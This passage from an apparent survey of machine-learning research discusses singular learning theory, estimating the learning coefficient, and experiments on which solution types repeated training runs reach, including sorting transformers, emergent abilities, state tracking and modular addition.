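The theory describes a *Bayesian* learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. After n examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to e^(−nL), where L is its average loss, times a prior that stands for the random start. Most of a region's probability comes from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's best. Their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, so the region's total is about e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the *free energy*:

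F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. In terms of description length, nL corresponds to the length needed to describe the mistakes, and λ log n to the length needed to describe the rule. The second term grows slowly with n because more data makes it worthwhile to specify the weights more precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) made this connection exact by proving that, if the network can represent the true distribution, some two-part code exceeds the ideal message length by λ log n, apart from smaller terms.

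Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0 and λ = 50:

| Examples n | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 |
| 42,600 | 533 | 533 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 |

The simple solution wins until n reaches about 42,600. The accurate solution's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only like log n, so the accurate solution eventually wins. If the two had exactly the same loss, no amount of data would reverse the preference for the simpler one. This applies to solutions that agree on all inputs like the training data and differ only on unfamiliar ones.

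Even then, λ may not distinguish the candidate solutions. In the two-weight model introduced at the start, every perfect fit has λ = 1/2, but their predictions on the input (2, −1) differ, and a Bayesian learner's prediction there depends entirely on its prior.

### When the intended solution costs more

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the free energy to argue that good training data may not be enough to get the behaviour developers want. They suppose that the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that it has the lowest possible loss. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so representing them accurately may require a complex solution. A rule of thumb that gets most cases right could have a higher loss but a much lower λ. A Bayesian learner prefers the rule of thumb as long as

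n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

The formula also suggests that the problem would go away if the training data more often included cases where the two solutions disagree. The frequency of these cases matters more than the total amount of data. Suppose the intended solution's λ is 1,000 higher than the rule of thumb's, and the rule of thumb adds 5 units of loss each time it goes wrong. If it goes wrong on one training example in a thousand, the intended solution wins after about 3 million examples. If it goes wrong on one in a million, the intended solution wins only after about 4.4 billion.

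Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. The calculation shows that a learner can prefer a simplistic solution despite perfect data, but it doesn't show that the undesirable solutions of a real language model have lower λ than the intended ones. That premise needs separate support, as it does in debates about scheming. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that shrinking a model after training, for example by pruning its weights, may worsen this problem because it sacrifices accuracy to reduce complexity.

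### Is trained behaviour close enough to Bayesian?

Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and doesn't compare the volumes of regions, so it may never reach the region a Bayesian learner would prefer. The theory also describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas a training run usually takes many steps on a fixed dataset. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, acknowledges that the Bayesian model leaves a gap and proposes testing the model's predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way.

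One such test supports the theory. Carroll and colleagues, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), trained transformers to infer a linear rule from a few examples in the input and apply it to a new case. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher estimated λ, in which they had memorised the rules used in training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that the transformers changed with more training steps much as a Bayesian learner would with more examples.

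Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move in the other direction, from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a general one with a lower λ, when both have almost no training loss. A Bayesian learner would prefer the general solution from the outset, so the free energy cannot explain why training reaches the memorising one first. They therefore use λ only to identify which solution is statistically preferred, and attribute the timing of the move to the dynamics of training. They defend the Bayesian comparison by arguing that SGD with a constant step size often approximates random sampling from a Bayesian distribution. But forecasting a particular run would require knowing whether it reaches the preferred solution before training stops.

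### Estimating the learning coefficient

Exact values of λ are hard to derive. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), this is difficult even for deep linear networks. Researchers therefore estimate it by adding noise to a trained network's weights as they follow the gradient, with a pull that keeps the weights near their starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss during sampling − loss at the trained weights),

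where β controls the amount of noise. For the loss w², the average loss is 1/(2nβ) if the pull is negligible, which gives the correct λ of 1/2. In a large network, the answer can depend on the step size, the noise level and the strength of the pull.

Carroll and colleagues looked for a range of settings in which the estimate stopped changing with the step size. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports tuning the sampler to keep it numerically stable. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the researchers rejected settings that produced spikes in the loss or gave different results in separate sampling runs. They left the question of how robust this procedure is to future work.

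Two studies offer partial replies. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which the true λ can be calculated. Samplers that adapt their steps to each parameter did best. Nobody knows the true λ for large transformers, so Urdshals and colleagues measured how much they could compress a model before its loss rose by a set amount, and compared this with the estimates of λ. In Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, higher estimates went with lower compressibility. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

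This supports using the estimates to compare networks that already exist. A forecast needs λ for solutions that a run hasn't reached yet, but the estimator can only start from trained weights. So someone would have to find each candidate solution first, just as Marty and colleagues had to isolate each candidate feature.

### Tasks that call for more complexity

The preference for simple solutions can also hurt performance on tasks that weren't designed to mislead a network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with activation functions optimised for each task. They represented each function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, then repeatedly trained a fresh network with it and adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by adding up how much its output rises and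 falls along straight paths between training examples.

Optimised activation functions hardly improved image classification. Starting from a ReLU, the search ended at a smooth variant that closely resembles the widely used GeLU. When the networks had to output the class of the same images as a number, the optimised functions clearly raised accuracy and produced more complex solutions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but optimised functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied across datasets.

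The largest differences came from arithmetic tasks with repeating patterns. On addition modulo 27, a network with an optimised activation function generalised about ten times faster than a ReLU network, with almost no delay after memorising. The activation functions optimised for modular addition looked like sine waves. Across 22 such tasks, a single activation function optimised for all of them averaged 61.5% on a score combining accuracy and speed of learning, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs. The target functions resemble function A, which has a short description but an output that changes constantly, so a preference for low frequencies works against the right solution.

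Changing the activation function also changed which of two features a network used. On images that paired a handwritten digit with a picture from CIFAR-10, ReLU networks relied on the digit alone, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. An activation function optimised for the CIFAR-10 picture made the network rely more on that picture, but with enough training the network still came to rely mainly on the digit. To find this function, Teney and colleagues needed validation images in which only the CIFAR-10 picture predicted the label.

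Teney and colleagues also found that complexity alone doesn't determine accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with optimised functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. They conclude that simplicity is only one dimension of inductive bias, and that predicting whether an architecture suits a dataset before training is still an open problem.

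## How many kinds of solution do repeated training runs reach?

Researchers can score candidate solutions in advance, or they can train the same network many times and see which solutions the runs reach. Hundreds of runs are practical only for small networks, so most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks. In some experiments, the runs fell into a few distinct groups, while in others they were widely spread.

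### Sorting with one attention layer or two

The clearest groups come from Gatmiry and colleagues' transformers, which sort lists of numbers. Each network writes out the sorted numbers one at a time, so at each step it must find the next larger number in the list. One attention layer is enough for this, but only the networks that use both of their attention layers can sort much longer lists.

To see which layers a trained network needs, Gatmiry and colleagues switched off one attention layer at a time and counted how many lists the network still sorted correctly. No network could sort without its first attention layer. Without the second, some networks still sorted almost every list and the rest sorted almost none. The researchers call a network *single-stage* if it can sort without the second attention layer and *two-stage* if it cannot.

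When a single-stage network has just written 40, its attention goes mostly to the next number in sorted order, but also to several slightly larger ones. Later parts of the network seem to pick the answer from this blend, and this is harder when the candidates are close together. If the numbers run from 1 to 256, neighbours in a sorted list are on average about 15 apart when the list has 16 numbers, 4 apart when it has 64, and 2 apart when it has 128. Close neighbours are rare enough in the training lists that a network can score almost perfectly on those lists without handling close neighbours reliably. The single-stage networks fail even on a short list of consecutive numbers in shuffled order.

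In two-stage networks, the first attention layer handles most of the cases where the next number is very close, and the second handles the larger gaps. At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to give the second a rough upper limit, so the second only has to search between the current number and that limit. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a number of their choice, the second layer's attention usually landed between the current number and the chosen one. Two-stage networks also stay more selective on long lists. On lists eight times as long as those in training, their first attention layer gives noticeable weight to about 3 numbers, compared with almost 9 in single-stage networks.

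### Small changes to the starting weights

The share of two-stage networks depends heavily on how large the random starting weights are in each layer. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 seeds at each of several settings:

| Starting scale, layer 1 | Starting scale, layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

Their tentative explanation is that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer solves the task alone, little error remains to train the second. The same thing happened in the linear example with two patterns and one shared target, where the faster pattern removed the error before the slower one had grown.

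The shares also depended on other settings. With 64 possible numbers, nearly all seeds produced single-stage networks, and with 512, most produced two-stage ones. When the researchers widened the network from 32 to 80 values per token, the share of two-stage networks fell from 100% to zero. They suggest that networks learn to use the second layer when the task is hard for their capacity. The 26% figure therefore applies to one set-up, not to sorting or transformers in general.

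A network's type also does not fully predict its behaviour. Some networks that the researchers had steered towards the two-stage solution relied too heavily on the second layer and did worse on long lists than other two-stage networks. With two heads in each attention layer instead of one, even single-stage networks sorted long lists. Transformers with four layers fell into four types, which needed only the first attention layer, the first two, the first three or all four. Only the type that needed a single layer failed on longer lists.

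### Two related tasks with different results

When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the two-stage networks did worse than the single-stage networks on longer lists. They had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. The single-stage networks handled these lists better but had more trouble with duplicates, which this task allowed.

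Duplicates are difficult because attention gives each item a weight proportional to e^score. Suppose the minimum has score a₁ and the second-smallest value appears n times with score a₂. The minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

a₁ − a₂ > log n.

Two copies require a margin of 0.69, and a hundred require 4.6. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second layer helps create such margins, though they haven't analysed these networks in detail.

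Their third task was to pay an amount by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 4 and 9 and an amount of 15, the right outputs are the remainders 6, 2, 1 and 0. Networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better when there were more kinds of coin than in training. But reliance on that layer varied widely instead of forming two tight groups, and it predicted performance less well. All three tasks involve looking up a number in a list, so we can't infer the number of solution types from the general kind of task.

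### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for clusters in test scores. They trained small transformers of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds per size. At many sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster. A counting task with 250 seeds per size also gave two clusters at some sizes. The clusters separate runs that handle longer inputs from runs that don't, but they don't show whether all successful runs use the same method.

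A grammar experiment connected the clusters to specific rules. The networks learned to turn statements into questions, but every question in the training data fitted both of two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "The dog that can't swim does bark", moving the first auxiliary gives "Can't the dog that swim does bark?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does the dog that can't swim bark?". On sentences like this, where the rules give different questions, a network scores 100% if it always moves the main clause's auxiliary and 0% if it always moves the first.

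With three layers, the scores of 80 seeds formed a single cluster around 70%, so most networks followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the networks were more consistent, but which rule they followed depended on the seed.

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, by resetting its last attention layer and output layer to random weights. They then trained each version further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many subjects. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, one cluster of models scored near 0% and the other scored 25%, the score expected from guessing, or higher.

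The models in the low cluster had not relearned the answer format. Those in the high cluster gave valid answers, and some had also recovered enough knowledge to beat guessing. So the clusters differed mainly in whether the models could answer multiple-choice questions at all, which is a much simpler difference than two ways of reasoning. The 80 versions also shared most of their starting weights, so they may vary less than models trained independently from scratch.

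### What the clusters mean for "emergent" abilities

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly in larger ones. The ability may require a certain model size, or the jump may come from how researchers score the answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the chance of a training run acquiring the ability rises gradually with model size.

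Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful ones score 90%:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Score of the median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The median run's score jumps from 0% to 90%, even though the chance of success rises steadily. Studies of scaling usually train one model at each size, so their results may show a sudden jump, a late jump or a score that goes up and down, depending on luck. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the same seed gives unrelated starting weights to models of different sizes.

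The results on addition resembled this example. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a real threshold, since successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in the networks of fixed depth. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone who trained a single small model could easily conclude that the task needs a larger one. In the counting task, widening the network at first lowered the average score because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

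Zhao and colleagues also checked whether their scoring had created the clusters. They had counted an answer as right only if every token was right, which can turn a smooth spread of error rates into two groups of scores. Suppose six runs make errors on 30%, 10%, 3%, 1%, 0.3% and 0.1% of tokens, each independently of the others. They would get about 0%, 1%, 30%, 67%, 89% and 96% of 40-token answers completely right. The error rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but the scores bunch up at both ends.

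They therefore scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, which has no cut-off between right and wrong. The addition runs still formed two clusters. For the MMLU models, they used the loss on the answers and applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values is from the closest single-peaked distribution. In the 10% mixture, the departure from a single peak was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The loss also revealed clusters among poorly performing models that were not visible in their accuracy scores. The ordinary training losses of the 80 models formed one smooth peak, so the clusters are unlikely to merely reflect how well each run trained overall.

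### Two ways to follow a shuffle

The evidence for the sorting types comes from a single test. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) reports two kinds of internal evidence for two other solution types. Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and to give the objects' order after each one.

One solution, the *associative algorithm*, merges neighbouring rearrangements. The first layer combines them in pairs, the next layer combines the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, because 2⁷ = 128. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result, just as (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4).

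The other solution, the *parity-associative algorithm*, first finds the parity of the combined rearrangement, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. The network does this by counting the odd rearrangements so far. Three objects have six possible orders, three odd and three even, so knowing the parity rules out half of them. The network then finds the right order among the rest by merging, as in the associative algorithm.

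To tell the solutions apart, Li and colleagues copied internal signals from one run of a model into another to see when the answer changed. They also trained simple classifiers to read the current order and its parity from each layer. The two tests always assigned a model to the same type. Both types appeared even when training runs differed only in the order of the data. The researchers found no sign that any model followed the rearrangements one at a time, although a transformer could in principle do so.

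Associative models also generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others did. Parity-associative models still predicted parity accurately at lengths where their predictions of the full order were unreliable. A model's type therefore helps predict what kind of errors it will make as well as how many.

GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not. Model size had little effect. Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm the models learned by first training them on a different task.

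For these counts, however, they classified models after 10,000 training steps by how the accuracy of parity and of the full order changed with length, without examining each model's internal signals. The counts are therefore not independent evidence that type predicts length generalisation. That evidence comes from the models they examined internally.

Models of the same type differed internally. In the parity-associative models for three objects, the internal signals for the six orders always formed a triangular prism, with the odd orders on one triangle and the even orders on the other. But the pairing between odd and even orders varied from model to model.

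### Runs that spread out

Older experiments on language tasks found no such clear groups. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples.

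All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. Every run was right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that a model cannot judge just by checking whether they contain the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

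These numbers don't fit two tight clusters at the extremes. If every run had scored either 0% or 66%, an average of 19% would imply a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is larger than the observed one. Many runs must therefore have scored in between. Random errors on a finite test can't explain the spread either, because even with only 100 test sentences, independent errors at 19% accuracy would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points.

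Finite tests exaggerate smaller differences between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC, a standard test. The standard deviation of the test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for unlimited data of the same kind was 0.21. For BERT-large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation between its runs was real.

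According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues lie in two basins. This split almost exactly matches a split by accuracy on these difficult sentences. The models in one basin made some use of sentence structure, while those in the other relied on which words the sentences contained. A wide range of scores can therefore hide two groups when the runs within each group also vary.

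Variation between seeds also occurs outside language. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues retrained practical systems, changing only choices that left ordinary test performance the same, such as the seed. They compared the models on *stress tests*, which compare performance between groups of people or types of case, change the data (for example, by adding noise to images), or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

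These tests check whether models from the same pipeline differ from one another. The models might all fail in the same way because the training data contain a misleading clue. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected were cancerous. The marks predict the diagnosis in the training data, so retraining with a new seed probably wouldn't remove that reliance. If the models behave differently from seed to seed, the data don't determine which solution training reaches. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in every application they studied, but their protocol was designed to detect the differences and doesn't show how many kinds of solution produce them.

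### Language models that drift apart and back together

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-word predictions differ between Pythia models trained from scratch with different seeds. They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more. If there are only two possible next words, and one model gives the first word a probability of 80% while another gives it 50%, the divergence from the first model to the second is about 0.28 bits.

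They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found four phases:

| Training steps | Models with different seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly change in similarity | Giving all words nearly equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | Quickly become more alike | Learning how common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Quickly become less alike | Starting to use the preceding words |
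| From 2,000 | Slowly become more alike again, if large enough | Making better use of long contexts |

Even while the models' predictions were moving apart, their loss fell almost continuously, so each model was still getting better at predicting its training text. In the last phase, the predictions of larger models converged faster, while those of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. The models were similar at the start because none had learned anything, but by the end they had learned partly different things.

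Agreement also depended on the word. The models converged on common words and function words such as "the", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than they started. This makes it less likely that a few solution types will cover everything a language model does, because two models may agree closely on frequent words but differ on the rare ones that carry much of a sentence's meaning. However, the largest of these models is small by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger ones may agree more.

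### How a test can create or hide clusters

Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the disagreement over pairs of models, which cannot show whether the models form groups. Suppose half the runs give an answer a probability of 30% and the other half give it 70%. Two runs chosen at random then differ by 20 percentage points on average. Runs spread evenly between 20% and 80% form no groups, but they also differ by 20 points on average.

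Runs that learned different things can also look alike when tested on only one kind of input. When McCoy and colleagues tested their BERT models on misleading passive sentences, all 100 runs scored between 0% and 4%. On misleading sentences with an added phrase such as "behind the manager", the same runs scored between 4% and 76%.

Strict scoring can make a group look more uniform than it is. In the sorting experiments, a list counted as correct only if the network got every number right. A network that gets each of 16 numbers right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would sort only about 3% of lists and so would appear to have failed almost completely. When Gatmiry and colleagues looked at individual numbers instead, the two-stage networks varied in how well they could sort without the second layer. The two main groups are still real, since they also separate clearly on longer lists,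 where the researchers scored each number individually.

Too few runs can also give the wrong number of types. If 26% of runs reach one type of solution and the rest reach another, five runs will all reach the same type about 22% of the time, and a researcher would miss the other type. A researcher could also mistake an unusual run for a type of its own.

Some apparent groups of solutions consist of runs that didn't train properly. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a GPT-2-sized language model with eight seeds. Five runs reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (lower is better), but the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Those three perform worse than the rest, so they provide little evidence about which good solutions training tends to reach. Oskin excluded them on quality alone, before measuring anything about how the models worked.

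Finally, researchers may choose settings that make several types likely. For minimum-finding and the coin task, Gatmiry and colleagues picked starting scales that made single-stage and two-stage networks about equally common. This makes the types easier to compare, but we can't infer from the resulting shares how often each type would appear under settings chosen for other reasons.

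## Are solutions that look different really different?

To count solution types, researchers must decide when two networks have learned the same method. A standard test case is *modular addition*, in which sums start again from 0 when they reach a fixed number p, like hours on a clock. When p = 12, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. Small networks learn this task perfectly, but researchers disagree about whether they learn one method or several.

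### Adding numbers as rotations

Many of these networks place the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, with the number t at the angle 2πkt/p. The whole number k is the *frequency*, and consecutive numbers are k/p of a full turn apart. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. Sums of p or more wrap around correctly because a full turn leads back to the same point. The network then scores each possible answer c and outputs the one with the highest score.

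Nanda and colleagues found this method in a small transformer in 2023. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named it the *Clock*. Its score for the answer c is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest when c = a + b. Computing this requires multiplication, since the cosine of α + β is cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β. Attention can multiply, because it scales what it reads from one input by a weight that depends on the inputs.

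Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention weights. Such a network can add the two points but has no attention weights to multiply them with, and it still learned to add perfectly modulo 59. It used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the *Pizza*. The network takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. Seen from the centre, the midpoint lies halfway between the two angles or exactly opposite, so the network has to double this angle to get the sum. It can do so with absolute values, which ReLUs can compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score becomes

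|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. If the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre, and its direction is hard to read.

Suppose p = 59, k = 1, a = 30 and b = 1. The first factor is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.03. The right answer, 31, scores 0.0266, while 30 and 32 both score 0.0265. The Clock's margin between the right answer and these two would be about 38 times as large. With the Pizza's margin, a slight error anywhere in the network could change the answer, so one frequency is not enough for it.

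Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently, so 30 and 1 need not be opposite each other. One Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined mainly used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, for which the first factor is 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. If the three scores count equally, the correct answer, 31, gets a total of 0.91, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 7 and 55, get 0.70. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and was 91.4% when they kept three.

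Two main findings suggested that the networks used different methods. First, slightly changing either input's vector in the constant-attention network had almost the same effect on the scores, as expected if the network averages the inputs. The two effects were 99% similar, compared with 33% in a network with learned attention. Second, when a single circle of the constant-attention network was isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

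However, the difference doesn't affect the answers. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, and both networks get all of them right. The sorting networks gave different answers on longer lists, but there are no further inputs on which these two could differ.

Most of the runs also fit neither name. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict test. With two to four layers, only 6% to 12% did. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

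### One method or two?

Networks can also mix features of both methods. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied networks with constant attention, which should use the Pizza. But the scores of their main network fitted the Clock formula better, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98, against 0.86 for the Pizza formula.

They traced this to weak signals at twice each neuron's main frequency. These signals add a term proportional to

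−cos(2πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which helps most where the Pizza is weakest. For 30 + 1 with k = 1, the Pizza's first factor is 0.03, but the first factor here is 0.999. The network therefore combines its inputs like a Pizza network and ends up with scores like a Clock network's. Most neurons in the other 150 networks that Yip and colleagues trained also had a second frequency twice the first.

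McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out the same algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says when remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime and so cannot be split into smaller factors. But each frequency can still narrow the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. For the answer 31, these are the numbers within two places of it:

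| Frequency | Numbers near 31 on the circle |
|---|---|
| 17 | 17, 24, **31**, 38, 45 |
| 3 | 50, 11, **31**, 51, 12 |
| 44 | 39, 35, **31**, 27, 23 |

Only 31 is in all three groups. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus p. By their bound, five random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of separating the right answer modulo 59 from every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. Nine are enough modulo 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically. When the networks learned addition modulo 66, which is not prime, they favoured frequencies that divide 66, which supports the comparison with remainders.

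The unified account describes an abstract procedure without specifying how the network carries it out. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. Zhong and colleagues describe the operations themselves, such as multiplying or taking absolute values, so both accounts can be true of the same networks.

The two sides do disagree about the Clock. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim that networks with learned attention and networks with constant attention hardly differ, even in their first hidden layer. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and examined the shape that each group's values form over all pairs of inputs. The shape is a flat disc, as in the Pizza, if each neuron treats a and b alike, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if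 each neuron's responses to a and b are unrelated. They prove that the circle the Clock requires cannot occur in this layer under their model of the neurons.

Across hundreds of trained networks, both kinds of attention led mostly to discs, as did a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

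Their own measurements still show a difference between the two architectures, though. When they recomputed Zhong and colleagues' test of whether both inputs affect the scores in the same way, the averages were far apart, although some individual networks overlapped. A few neurons in the learned-attention networks also responded directly to the sum, as neurons in a Clock network do. The evidence suggests that pure Clock networks are rare or absent, but not that attention makes no difference.

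| What researchers compare | Networks with learned and constant attention |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same on all 3,481 inputs |
| Abstract procedure | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the first hidden layer | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Operations on the inputs | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Frequencies and parameters | Different from run to run, even with the same architecture |

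The number of solution types therefore depends on the level of description. A very general description, such as "adds modulo 59", puts all successful networks into one type but gives no information about how they might fail. If the description includes every weight, each run is its own type.

### Cores that recur across runs

One can compare just the parts of networks that their performance depends on, rather than whole networks. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for directions in a network's hidden state that vary a lot between inputs and strongly affect the output. A set of such directions is an *algorithmic core* if the network still performs well with only these directions and falls to about chance without them.

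Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers with different seeds on a four-state Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Each network had a 64-dimensional hidden state with a three-dimensional core. The cores of different networks were nearly at right angles (75° to 90°), but they carried almost the same information. After the best linear matching, their values had an average correlation of about 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule to how each core changed from one step to the next. The rule's eigenvalues, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates, closely matched those of the true process.

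These results are less surprising than they sound. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are usually nearly at right angles to each other, so the angles suggest only that each run used its own coordinates. Four points that don't lie in one plane span three dimensions, so we would expect a three-dimensional core if each of the four states has its own point. A linear rule fitted to the moves between these points would then have the right eigenvalues almost automatically. The experiment shows that the networks learned the process, but the task left little room for different methods.

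Modular addition allows more variation between solutions. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53, and all three developed cores that work by rotation, but with different frequencies. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. Weight decay favours this growth because many small weights can give the same margin as a few large ones with a smaller sum of squares. So even within a single run, the details can change a lot after the network has learned the task.

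The method also found similarities between larger models. Schiffman studied how six language models from the GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, choose between singular and plural verbs. In each model, this choice depended mainly on one direction in a late layer. When he reversed the model's position along that direction after the words "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01, and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. The positions of the same sentences along the models' respective directions correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 across model families.

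Schiffman also tested a task with more steps. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to work out that the next name is Mary. Its ability to do this depended on cores at two places in the text, the repeated name and the last word. A linear map from the first core to the second, fitted in one model and transferred to another, predicted on average 60% of the second core's response to a change in the first. A map fitted in the target model itself predicted 77%.

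These are strong similarities for models with different architectures and training data. But grammatical number has only two values in English, so one direction is a natural way to store it, and both tasks are narrow compared with what language models do. Comparing the six models also doesn't show how often repeated runs of one training procedure agree. Only the experiments on artificial tasks tested that, and they used three seeds per task, too few to rule out that some runs learn a second method.

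In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-million-parameter language model four times, with different random seeds, to compare how the models developed. For many words in context, they measured how small changes to each of the model's 16 attention heads affected both the prediction of that word and the overall loss. They then mapped the words, placing those with similar measurements close together.

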